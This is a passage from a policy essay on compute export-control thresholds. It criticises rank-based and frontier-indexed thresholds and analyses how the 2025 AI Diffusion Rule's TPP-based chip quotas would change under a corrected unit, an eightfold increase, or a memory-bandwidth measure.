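Manufacturers would have less certainty than with a fixed threshold. The list comes out twice a year, so a company that signs a contract today for delivery in a year can't know whether the computer will need a licence. Entries are also voluntary and self-reported. In 2006 Commerce defended its use of the list by arguing that a company caught exaggerating would lose credibility and sales. That reasonably answers the concern about exaggeration, but manufacturers could also raise the threshold honestly by entering more of their large machines.

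The worst problem with a threshold based on rank is that it rises as computers get faster and more dangerous. If every computer on the list becomes ten times as fast, the threshold set by the 500th place also rises tenfold, and machines that needed a licence a few years earlier can be exported without one. But a weapons calculation that needed 10,000 MTOPS still needs only 10,000. A rank therefore suits a government that wants to stay ahead of its rivals, or a regulator with time to examine only 20 models, but not a rule meant to stop someone from getting a particular capability.

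A threshold tied to the largest known training run has the same weakness. Erben and colleagues give the example of setting it at a tenth of that run's compute. If the largest run took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵. A run ten times as large would raise the threshold to 5 × 10²⁶ and exempt every model between the old and new thresholds, although none of them had become safer. Developers could also influence the threshold by choosing when to disclose their largest runs.

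Indexes are more useful for triggering a review than for setting a limit. A law could require the regulator to reconsider its threshold whenever, say, more than 30 models exceed it or a mass-market chip comes within 10 percent of it. Officials would then have to respond to changes in the market, but they would still choose the threshold themselves.

### One quota revised in three ways

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, shows how much these kinds of revision can differ. It would have limited most countries that were neither close US allies nor under an arms embargo to 790,000,000 TPP of advanced chips each (about 50,000 H100s) from 2025 to 2027. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the bureau announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

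A separate exception allowed each buyer to receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Data-centre operators that passed a security review had their own quotas, which didn't count towards the national one. Each could install up to 633 million TPP per country in early 2025, and this limit rose in steps to 5,064 million in 2027. At 15,825 TPP per chip, those figures are exactly 40,000 and 320,000 H100s, so officials apparently chose the quotas in H100s and then converted them.

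The bureau wanted the operators' quotas to stay about 12 months behind the clusters needed for the most advanced models. Publishing three years of quotas in advance gave companies more certainty than any index could, but the quotas depended on a forecast of how fast those clusters would grow. Four government departments were to review the figures every year and set quotas for the period after 2027.

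The next table applies the national quota to newer chips. The third column leaves the unit and the quota as written. The fourth corrects the unit by replacing TPP with training speed and keeps the quota equal to 49,900 H100s. It uses the rough values for 8-bit and 4-bit operations from the experiments described earlier. The last column keeps TPP but raises the quota eightfold, as the schedule for operators did.

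| Chip | TPP | Chips allowed as written | Chips allowed with the unit corrected | Chips allowed with the quota raised eightfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,830 | 49,900 | 49,900 | 399,200 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 21,900 | 14,100 to 21,900 | 175,600 |
| Blackwell Ultra (GB300) | 60,000 | 13,200 | 8,500 to 13,200 | 105,300 |
| Rubin, at its training speed | 140,000 | 5,600 | 3,600 to 5,600 | 45,100 |

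As written, the quota lets a country that buys newer chips do up to 56 percent more training than one that buys H100s, depending on how much a 4-bit operation contributes to training. Correcting the unit removes that advantage. It also helps countries with older chips. TPP overstates how much training an A100 can do, so the number of A100s allowed would rise from about 158,000 to 285,000. Engineers could settle the correction with better measurements of 4-bit training, because it doesn't require anyone to decide how much training a country should be able to do.

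Raising the quota eightfold has a much larger effect, and whether it is right cannot be determined by measurement. That depends on how far behind the frontier the United States wants other countries to be and how much business it is willing to lose to keep them there. The four departments would be the right bodies to decide this, and they should publish their reasons.

If the government instead became more concerned about how many AI agents a country could run, it might write the quota in memory bandwidth, which matters more for generating text. A quota equal to the bandwidth of 49,900 H100s would allow only 34,800 H200s, although the two chips have the same TPP and train models at about the same speed. This change would give the quota a new purpose, and Congress should decide whether to adopt that purpose, even if officials could describe the change as a better measure of computing power.

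Any of these revisions could affect chips already in use, because the quota covered everything a country had installed. A country that had lawfully bought 21,900 B200s could be over the limit the day after a correction. The Diffusion Rule protected shipments already on their way when compliance began, giving them about a month to arrive. A revision to the unit would need to protect installed chips as well. The simplest approach is to count each chip permanently at the score it had when it was exported and apply the new unit only to later shipments. The old inaccuracy would last as long as the old chips do, but this is reasonable because it avoids making past purchases unlawful.
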